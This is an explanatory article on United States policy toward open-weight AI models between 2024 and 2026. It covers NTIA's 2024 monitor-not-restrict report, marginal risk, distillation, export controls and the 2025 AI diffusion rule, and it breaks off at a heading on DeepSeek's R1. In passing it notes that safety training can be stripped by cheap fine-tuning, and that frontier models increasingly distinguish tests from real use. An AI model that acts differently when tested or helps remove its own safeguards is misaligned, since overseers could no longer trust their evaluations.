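# United States government policy on open-weight AI models, 2024 to 2026

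## What open weights are and what a government can do about them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can only send it requests. Between 2024 and 2026 the United States government had to decide whether companies should remain free to publish weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restrictions. A year later the White House's AI Action Plan promoted American open-weight models. During 2026 officials argued over Chinese models and pre-release testing.

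### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the model text (trillions of small units of it for the largest models) and adjust the numbers until the outputs meet the objective. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, describes the weights as an encoding of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can therefore run the model without paying to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading systems.

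Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders cannot use Google's Flamingo at all. Midjourney lets people use its image generator through its own application. Anthropic's customers can call Claude 4 from their own software, and OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, or train it a little further on their own data, without giving them the weights. All four models are closed. Users can download the weights of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. BLOOM, from a research collaboration, also came with its training data and code, under a licence that limits some uses. A fully open model comes with all of these and no limits on use.

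People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires the developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. Anyone must also be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Llama does not meet the code or licence requirements. Someone who downloads only the weights can test how the model behaves but has no record of its training data, which matters when the user has reason to distrust the developer.

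A frontier model is one of the most capable models, open or closed, at a given date, so few keep the label for long. Most frontier models have been closed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. When this lag, known as the open-closed gap, is short, anyone may soon be able to download a model that can do what closed models do today. American documents also use an older term, dual-use foundation model, from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It covers general models with at least 10 billion parameters that could pose serious security risks.

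### What changes once the weights are public

Publishing weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, repair it for every user at once, or cut off a customer who abuses it. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can do none of this. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a listing, and Bengio and colleagues think that is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party can shut down. Stopping the use of very large models is somewhat easier because, as NTIA observed, they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent takedown requests, whereas a small model can run on a laptop.

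Users can also change the model. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and much of the appeal of open-weight models is that people can adapt them to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. A bank or hospital can run one on its own machines without sending records to an outside company. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces both the benefits and the dangers to the same five properties: broad access, easy customisation, local use, the impossibility of recall, and weak monitoring. The developer no longer sees what anyone does with the model, which protects a hospital's privacy but also a criminal's.

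Users who can modify an open-weight model can also modify its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. The developer of a closed model can run filters on its own servers and watch for abuse. Someone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can leave the filters out and undo the training. Users also find wordings that get past a closed model's safeguards, but the company can notice and respond.

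Developers have tried to build protection into the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained on data with harmful material removed can resist harmful retraining about ten times better than models given defences after training, though removing the material may weaken useful abilities. They also report that OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes as a test and found that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. But other researchers have disabled safeguards by retraining models, and nobody yet has a dependable way to measure how well such protections would hold against a real attacker.

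Hardly anyone in the policy debate disputes this. In July 2026, thirty-two technology companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged the US government to support open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories conceded "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders against cyberattack need models comparable to the attackers', and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The two sides disagree about how much publishing weights adds to dangers that already exist.

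### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that publishing weights adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing it. If a model can draft a convincing scam email, but free chatbots and a few minutes of web searching can produce one just as good, publishing its weights adds almost no risk, even if the email is harmful. If the same model could find unknown flaws in hospital software, and no publicly available tool came close, the marginal risk would be large.

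Evidence about marginal risk is hard to get. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to bioweapons, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed it. NTIA nonetheless made marginal risk the standard in its July 2024 report, and people still debate the issue in those terms.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a marginal-risk test can miss risk that accumulates over many releases. If each of twenty successive releases raises some risk by 2 per cent over the release before, each increase looks negligible, but the risk ends up almost 50 per cent higher than at the start. The test also gets easier to pass as dangerous models become more common, because every release joins the baseline for the next one, whether it came from California or China. NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one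 more.

Developers also have to judge a model's risk before publishing it, although much of the harm depends on what other people do to it afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1. Its stronger reasoning made misuse more practical as long as users could still get past its safeguards, and further fine-tuning could weaken those safeguards again. A comparison on release day captures only part of this risk. Testing has also become harder because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

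### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A company might send a million questions to a rival's stronger model, save the answers, and train its own smaller model to give similar ones. The smaller model gains a good part of the stronger model's ability, even though the company never gets the rival's weights. If the company then publishes its own model's weights, abilities that the rival meant to sell by the request become available for free, and nobody can recall the published weights.

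Distillation is routine in AI development, and the thirty-two signatories of July 2026 asked policymakers not to confuse its ordinary uses with unlawful extraction. Hedlin proposes that closed labs sell distillation rights to American developers of open-weight models. The dispute is over companies that distil someone else's closed model without permission. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing so.

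### Who can act, and when

Three of the federal bodies that deal with open weights are in the Commerce Department. NTIA studies the question and advises; it wrote its 2024 report because Biden's order had asked the department for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls and decides who needs a licence to send what to whom. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and foreign models. By late 2026 its official NIST page used a new name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though earlier assessments carry the old one. The change fits President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*.

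The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president. Its director, Michael Kratsios, accused China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns in a 2026 memo, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In Congress, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party comes up most often. It holds hearings, publishes reports and can press for laws, but it cannot itself order a company to withhold a model. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo, which Mahmood, a witness at the committee's April hearing, cited in written testimony on distillation.

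These bodies have seven main tools among them. Three can act before the weights are out:

- Voluntary testing. Developers give CAISI a model before release, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what it is capable of. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, the count stood at more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI also tests models after release. American open-weight models reportedly fall outside the White House's August 2026 testing arrangement, as Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, noted.
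- Export controls. BIS can require a licence before a technology goes abroad, and since posting a file on the internet sends it everywhere, a licence rule for weights has to bite before publication. The department can also reach closed models: in June 2026 it demanded a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company, which could not verify every user's nationality, switched them off worldwide, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes.
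- Public funding. The government can pay for open-weight models to exist. Hedlin suggests an advance market commitment, a promise to pay a fixed sum to any American lab whose model meets set criteria for performance and safety.

The other four mostly act once a model is out, though a company that sees them coming may change its plans earlier:

- The Entity List. BIS publishes this list of foreign organisations and people who may receive specified US exports only under licence. It can make it harder for a Chinese developer to get American chips for its next model, but it does not remove the last one from anybody's computer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, carried a proposal in 2026 to use it against companies that distil American models.
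- Purchasing rules. An agency can refuse to buy or run a particular model, or give preference to another. Hedlin wants a preference for secure American open-weight models in agencies that need to customise a model and host it themselves.
- Liability. The law can make someone pay for harm, which gives developers a reason to take care. With open weights, Bengio and colleagues caution, it is unclear who should answer for a model that somebody else has modified.
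- Advisories. Agencies can publish a warning that binds nobody, as the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did over distillation in September 2026.

The bluntest measure would be a ban on publishing certain weights, which would also act before release. Hedlin reports that some AI safety experts expect one "before too long" and argues that it would cede the market to China. Industry is lobbying against such restrictions. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the Business Software Alliance had appealed to Congress. A ban would be hard to apply abroad, because American law can stop an American company before it publishes, but a company in China can post its weights without Washington's permission. For Chinese models, the government is therefore mostly limited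 to measures that apply after release, to buyers, hosting services and the supply of chips.

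## The NTIA report of July 2024: monitor, do not restrict

The Commerce Department's July 2024 report originated in the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6, he gave the department 270 days to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with published weights and report back with recommendations (Federal Register, 2023). NTIA was to do this work in consultation with the State Department. Biden saw substantial benefits and substantial security risks in such models, and the one risk he named was that users could remove the safeguards. He left companies free to publish weights in the meantime.

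Another section did place a duty on developers. It told the department to make companies report on any potential dual-use foundation model they were building, open or closed. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the department set better criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. NTIA's monitoring plan later relied on these reports.

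### The consultation

NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024. Alan Davidson, the agency's head, said that the accessibility of open-weight models could spread innovation but "also poses serious risks". The request for comment, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), contained dozens of questions and set a deadline of 27 March. NTIA asked how long open models took to match closed ones, and whether "widely available" should mean 10,000 recipients or a million. It also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights once they were public, and what hosting services such as Hugging Face should do. It received 332 comments and held two public events. NTIA drew on these for much of the material in its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which went to the president that July.

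Many of the comments that NTIA quoted favoured openness. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, argued that companies should be free to publish even frontier models, and that the biggest risks it saw were those a ban would create. GitHub, the code-hosting service, thought the evidence did not justify restrictions. Meta asked the agency to judge open models by their marginal risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, made much the same request and spent several pages on whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights (CDT, 2024).

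OpenAI made the most concrete argument on the other side. Working with Microsoft, it had disrupted hackers tied to foreign governments who were using its GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models. It told NTIA that it could not have done so if the weights had been public, because the hackers would have run the models on their own machines. NTIA noted that the hackers had chosen closed models although open ones were available, and concluded that keeping weights private might not keep such people away. But open models in early 2024 were generally less capable than GPT-4, and the hackers may have wanted the better tool, which weakens NTIA's inference.

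The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a middle position. It did not yet want export controls on models, but it wanted the government to draft them so that they would be ready. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal agency, also commented that it expected responsibly developed open models to be generally less prone to harm and misuse than models that outsiders cannot audit.

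### Which models and which risks counted

Under Biden's order, a dual-use foundation model has at least "tens of billions" of parameters and either has dangerous abilities or could easily be modified to have them. The order gives three examples of such abilities: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards does not exempt a model. NTIA set the third example aside almost entirely, explaining in a note that the AI agents of 2024 could not yet do complex or open-ended work on their own.

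The agency treated the size requirement as a minimum of 10 billion parameters. This excluded the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests. It also excluded Evo, a model with about 7 billion parameters that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million parameters that people have used to make sexual images of children. NTIA admitted that size was a poor guide to ability and discussed several of these models anyway. It advised later policymakers to consider nine other features as well, including training data, computing power and test performance.

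Its test of marginal risk was narrower than the comparison Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. A risk had to meet three conditions, and so did a benefit:

1. Publishing the weights makes a difference. A danger that open and closed models pose equally does not count.
2. The danger exceeds what smaller models and technologies other than AI, such as search engines, already pose.
3. The danger comes from future models, over and above the models whose weights are already public. This condition matters mostly for restrictions.

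Researchers mostly study models that already exist, so hardly any evidence from 2024 could meet the third condition. This shortage of evidence, which NTIA acknowledged, largely explains why the agency reached no conclusion on whether open weights do more harm than good.

### What the agency found in each area

NTIA called the marginal cyber risk of open models unclear. It thought that in the near term they might add most to attackers' abilities in phishing and similar deception. Free hacking tools such as Metasploit already existed, and experienced hackers might not switch. Defenders also benefit, because they can tune open models on confidential data, and academics without a large model can use open ones to study safety.

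The report made geopolitical arguments both for and against restricting open weights. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to slow the training of powerful models in rival countries, but a country short of chips could download a model that an American company had already trained. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the agency that leading Chinese labs had reused the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models. NTIA listed possible military uses, including target recognition and drone swarms. On the other hand, if foreign developers build on American open models, they have less reason to adopt a rival's, and the United States keeps more influence over how the world uses AI. The agency did not know how much American weights had helped any country's military. Officials would return to both arguments over the next two years.

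NTIA's firmest finding of harm concerned sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a set of photographs and then produce unlimited pictures, overwhelming police and platform moderators. NTIA judged that open models had increased this risk beyond that posed by closed models and older tools. Yet the models responsible had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a rule for dual-use foundation models would have missed them. The agency was less sure about political deepfakes, since people could make those with closed tools too. In January 2024, someone had used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in calls that discouraged New Hampshire residents from voting. The agency found researchers divided on disinformation, with some arguing that propaganda is much harder to distribute than to write.

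NTIA doubted that open weights would change who led in AI competition or research. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the requested budget for the National AI Research Resource, a proposed federal programme to give researchers computing power, was $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA expected most of the gains to go to companies that build products on top of models. A start-up can base a legal-analysis service on free weights, for example, without worrying that its supplier will cut it off. The agency also noted that free weights could make the market look more competitive than it was, because a few companies would still hold most of the computing power and skilled staff. A large company might also publish weights to make its own technology the standard.

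### Weapons as a worked example

NTIA's reasoning is easiest to follow for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it worked through the steps from evidence to a sample response.

It began with how open weights could help a would-be attacker. Researchers had stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. An attacker could then train the model further on specialist material. The Johns Hopkins centre reported that, less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. People who download the weights can try to add a dangerous ability that the developer deliberately left out. So the first condition, that publication makes a difference, looked plausible.

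The second condition was the obstacle to restrictions. NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than information already on the internet, though a note mentions AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, as a possible exception. Information may not be the main barrier, since an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

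The Johns Hopkins centre pointed out that none of the small studies so far had tested models deliberately trained on virology literature, or a chatbot used together with a biological design tool. The finding of no extra help therefore applied to little beyond the general-purpose models of the time.

NTIA concluded that the marginal risk was unknown and asked for more research, with separate work on each type of weapon. It said this assessment might change for models trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data, or for models much better at reasoning through many steps. Six months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which was strong at that kind of reasoning. By the agency's own logic, it was time to test again, although R1's reasoning ability does not mean that it could help anyone make a weapon.

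### Restrict, monitor or promote

Restriction was one of three policies NTIA compared. It could include a ban on publication, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, or staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually as it learns about the risks. Restriction might slow rival states and keep a model trained on dangerous biological data away from amateurs. But it would also hold back safety research and make models harder to inspect, and it might push investment and talent abroad. If other countries let their companies publish similar models, the danger would remain. Some commenters also expected restrictions to violate the First Amendment, by analogy with court rulings on software code.

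Under monitoring, officials would keep testing models, build up expertise and prepare to intervene. This would give them time and let them target particular risks. The drawbacks were cost, a burden that would fall hardest on small companies, and the chance that the government would spend heavily without reducing risk much.

Promoting open models meant either leaving the market alone or supporting them with subsidies and purchasing rules. This option would place the lightest regulatory burden on developers and help researchers most. The NTIA's main worry was that the government would lose track of developments. If a model that created new biological threats appeared, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could obtain it.

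NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models and not to restrict their weights "at this time". It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would cut off evidence, because outsiders learn about these models largely by using them. Monitoring would leave the government free to impose restrictions later. NTIA also wanted the government to support openness through research funding, possible subsidies and diplomacy.

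### Collect, evaluate, act

The programme had three steps, which NTIA's *Recommendations* lays out in most detail.

Under the report's plan for collecting evidence, officials would encourage audits of AI models and, where the law allowed, require them. They would pay special attention to the best closed models, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. The government would fund outside research and do its own. It would also decide which dual-use foundation models should be tested before anyone published their weights, and release the results as far as possible. The main part of the plan was a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would keep one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of responses to consider once a threshold was reached. An indicator could be technical, such as the ability of an AI agent to manipulate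 its surroundings, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily they can buy certain materials.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would track the gap between open and closed models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway" because it is the time available for a decision. They would also write better definitions of which models deserve attention, since parameter counts go out of date, and hire technical, legal and social-science staff.

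Under the report's plan, the government would consider intervening once a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could stop a model's release altogether, or keep the weights private while letting the public use the model through the developer's servers. It could also leave models unrestricted and instead tighten rules on dangerous materials, improve email filters or help victims.

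NTIA set no thresholds. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and much of its recommendation was about building that capacity.

In an appendix, NTIA gave one illustration, for the risk that AI lets more people build a weapon. The evaluators would establish how much training a person still needs when the model is helping, and how hard the materials are to get. The answers point to a cell in a grid:

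| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
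| Specialist supplier, light rules | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | no action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | models | models | no action | no action |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for particular classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling who can retrain a closed model on sensitive data such as biological sequences. The entries are choices an agency might make. NTIA stressed that subject experts would have to write the real versions, but the grid still gives a good idea of how officials were thinking. Restricting models is the only choice in two cells, where the materials are already heavily regulated and the model makes up for the user's lack of training. In every other cell, an agency could leave open weights alone and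 act on something else.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that monitoring comes too late. If testers found, a month after a model's release, that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, copies would already be widespread and a restriction would achieve little. NTIA conceded in its summary that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability.

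The report answered that if closed models reach a capability first, officials can study them and act before open models catch up. In 2024 the commenters disagreed about how long that would take. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the gap at about 18 months, and Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was shrinking because an open model had needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI doubted that anyone could give a reliable general figure.

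This answer becomes weaker as the gap shrinks. Hedlin cites a British estimate from July 2026 that put the gap at four to seven months for cyber abilities. Biden had allowed nearly nine months just to consult the public and write a report. Before open models caught up, officials would have to test the closed model, decide that it had crossed a threshold, find a legal power to use and write a rule that could survive a lawsuit. They could manage this only if they had done most of the work beforehand, and NTIA did not examine legal authority in any detail. They would also have this time only if closed labs reached the ability first and let the testers in.

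Government action can still help after a model is released. Rules on the sale of dangerous materials work just as well after a release as before it, and NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective measures would lie outside the model. This argument is reasonable for weapons that need scarce ingredients, but weaker for cyberattacks, where the attacker needs little beyond a computer.

A second complaint is that the report contains little about future models, which NTIA also conceded. This is awkward because, under the agency's own third condition, a restriction can do the most good for models that do not exist yet. In NTIA's defence, predictions about AI in 2024 were unreliable, and a government that regulated on guesses might have regulated the wrong thing. But the Johns Hopkins proposal did not need an accurate forecast. Officials could have drafted rules for dangerous biological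 models without putting them into effect, and the drafting would have exposed any legal problems early. NTIA's sample grid was a small step toward this.

The marginal-risk test also favours release when evidence is thin. NTIA was formally neutral, finding the evidence insufficient in both directions, but a company may publish unless the government shows a reason to stop it, and the agency wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the heaviest restrictions. A lack of evidence therefore has the same effect as evidence of safety. This matters because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot recall published weights.

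NTIA's report provides grounds for a reply. The test discounts uncertain benefits as well as uncertain risks. Restrictions can also do lasting damage if researchers and investors move abroad permanently. And leaving weights public lets the government learn things it would never otherwise learn.

Whether monitoring is enough depends on how bad the worst case could be. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for phishing emails, where the harm is spread across many small incidents and defenders can adapt, but it is much harder to justify for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. Testing before release would ease the problem, because it produces evidence while the developer can still keep the weights private. NTIA recommended such testing for some open models but left the criteria to others.

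### What later governments kept

Biden's officials followed the advice in their last weeks in office, when they exempted open models from a new export rule for model weights. On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the 2023 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the basis for requiring developers to report on training and red-team tests, a requirement that NTIA had counted among the government's first steps towards collecting evidence. The 2023 order had also launched the AI Talent Surge, a federal hiring drive that NTIA wanted to continue.

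The testing NTIA wanted fared better. NTIA had looked to the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, to test leading models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI. Since September 2025 it has published work on open-weight models, which comes close to the comparison of open and closed models' abilities that NTIA wanted.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that the Congressional Research Service found shared some similar tasks with Biden's. It sets up voluntary national-security oversight of certain frontier models but does not require licences. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to act for national defence. Trump's order instead refers to working "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). The larger change for open-weight models came in August 2026,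 when American ones reportedly fell outside the testing arrangement. NTIA had wanted the government to select some of them for testing before release.

Encouraging openness, a secondary part of NTIA's advice, became the main theme of the AI Action Plan in July 2025. No agency appears to have published the risk portfolio, a set of indicators, thresholds and prepared responses that officials were supposed to use to decide when to change course. As a result, in 2026 there was still no agreed level of risk at which the federal government would stop an American company from publishing its weights.

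## January to May 2025: an export rule that spared open weights, and DeepSeek

Less than six months after NTIA advised against restricting open weights, another part of the Commerce Department put that advice into an export rule. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. Most of it dealt with advanced chips and capped how many could go to most countries. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open-weight models. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, describes the licence requirement as the first US export control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration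 announced that it was dropping the rule.

### The control on closed weights

The rule added code 4E091 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of controlled goods and technologies. The code covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, the same threshold that Biden's 2023 order had used to decide which developers had to report to the government. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. The bureau's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described 10²⁶ as the level at which controls would "initially" apply.

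BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability because models trained with more compute generally perform better and developers set the amount before training starts. It acknowledged that better measures might emerge. It did not restrict smaller models because copies of their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

A company needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere abroad. BIS would normally refuse if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those countries could store weights in most places without a licence, but not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The storage site also had to meet strict security standards. For example, if someone could copy the weights out through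 a network connection in six months or less, the operator had to limit that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface. BIS also claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

BIS worried that the weights of a controlled model could leak. It reasoned that one stolen copy could spread everywhere, and that a terrorist group holding the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently. BIS put no new limits on sending requests to a controlled model over the internet, so foreign customers could still use one that way.

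The rule exempted two kinds of model at or above the threshold. The first was any model with published weights, whoever had published them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, ends its data-centre guidelines with a clause headed "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which nothing in the guidelines prevents a company from publishing weights, data or code. The second was any closed-weight model less capable than the best open one. BIS argued that nobody with bad intentions would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would judge which open model was the most powerful. A company could classify its own model or ask BIS to do it.

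### A model that moves in and out of control

The second exclusion tied the threshold to the best published model, so it could change over time. BIS exempted a closed model if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to train a model that matched the best published one on widely used benchmarks. Controls therefore began at 10²⁶ operations or at that matching figure, whichever was higher.

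Suppose an American company wanted to give a Brazilian firm a copy of the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Brazil was outside the favoured group, so the company would have needed a licence and probably would not have got one. The table follows the same model through three situations, using invented figures.

| Situation | Operations needed to match the best open model | Control begins at | The company's model | Extra training allowed on open weights |
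|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | controlled | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Someone publishes a much stronger open model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | exempt | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Better methods make that open model cheaper to match | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | controlled again | 3.75 × 10²⁵ |

In the second situation, the company can send its weights to Brazil without permission, although its model has not changed. The result in the third situation follows from the literal wording, but BIS almost certainly did not intend it, because the company's model is still weaker than one that anybody can download. BIS explained that closed models less powerful than the best open one would need no licence. The problem arises because BIS measured ability in operations, and the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling.

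The last column shows how much further training someone could give a published model, and then keep the result private, without export controls applying to it. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the matching figure, whichever was higher. BIS allowed this because users often need to adapt open models.

The company in the example needed a licence to give its weights to one firm in Brazil, but not to post them online for the whole world, including China. If the model was the best open one at the time, publishing it would also remove the licence requirement for every closed model below its level. A Chinese lab that released a strong enough open model would likewise loosen the controls on American closed models.

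NTIA had advised officials to watch open models and consider acting as the risks grew, but under the diffusion rule the government controlled fewer models as open ones improved. The two are consistent only if BIS treated the rule as a way to protect secrets, because a better open model makes a weaker closed one less worth protecting, even if the open model is itself more dangerous.

### Why export law leaves published technology alone

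The exemption for published weights followed a general principle of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. With few exceptions, these rules do not cover unclassified technology or software that is already published, meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Journal articles, library books and files on public websites can all qualify. A company generally does not need an export licence to publish its own confidential technology. Weights that anyone can download under a permissive licence easily fit the definition, but it is less certain that weights qualify if their licence limits who may use or share them.

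One reason for the principle is that refusing a licence to send a file to Tehran achieves nothing if anyone there can download it. Another is that scientists and engineers depend on publishing openly.

The third reason is the First Amendment. In the 1990s Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that kept him from posting encryption code on his website. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected expression, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is harder to argue that weights are protected, because a training process sets these billions of numbers and nobody can read them as an argument or an instruction. But a government that required a licence before publication would have to defend the requirement in court.

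Officials, not Congress, set the exclusion's present form in regulations, and they have made exceptions to it. For example, some files for 3D-printing guns remain controlled even when posted online. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of models above some level of capability, though it would not bind foreign developers with no American ties.

The department can still control things other than published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at the right "chokepoints". The most obvious is chips, since a lab needs them to train a model before releasing it, and another is rented computing power. In the diffusion rule, BIS warned cloud companies that if they trained a model above the threshold for the American subsidiary of a firm from outside the favoured group, the weights might go to the parent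 company without a licence. The department can also control unpublished weights and, as its June 2026 demand to Anthropic showed, can try to control foreign access to closed models.

### What BIS was thinking about open weights

BIS gave several reasons for leaving open models out. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials across the government judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed labs had better, secret training methods. BIS also found that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". It mentioned small groups that study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies that had built leading translation software on open weights. Citing NTIA's report, it promised to keep monitoring the risks.

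The first two reasons describe conditions in January 2025, which could change. BIS also believed that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would make it significantly easier to threaten national security, and that access to the weights made it easier to remove safeguards. If so, an open model of that size would pose the same danger that led BIS to control closed ones. BIS promised to reassess the exemption if the risks rose but, like NTIA before it, did not say what level of risk would end it.

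*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and contends that the exemptions made the weight control "largely symbolic". That is fair for open models, which the rule was never meant to restrict, but less fair for closed ones. The storage standards could have made theft harder, and the licence rule would have affected where companies kept copies of their best models. Still, BIS noted that developers already guarded their most advanced weights closely, so the rule mostly required them to do more of what they already had reason to do.

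China was the main concern behind the rule, especially its limits on chips, but it played little part in the reasoning on open weights. BIS mentioned foreign models mainly to explain why controls on weaker models would fail. It did not argue that American open models should win users abroad before Chinese ones did, although NTIA had raised a version of that argument the previous July. Officials at that point tolerated and watched open weights as long as the benefits outweighed the risks. They may have had other motives that a legal notice would leave out, such as avoiding a First Amendment lawsuit, but they were clearly relying on open models being well behind closed ones.

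### A new president and DeepSeek's R1

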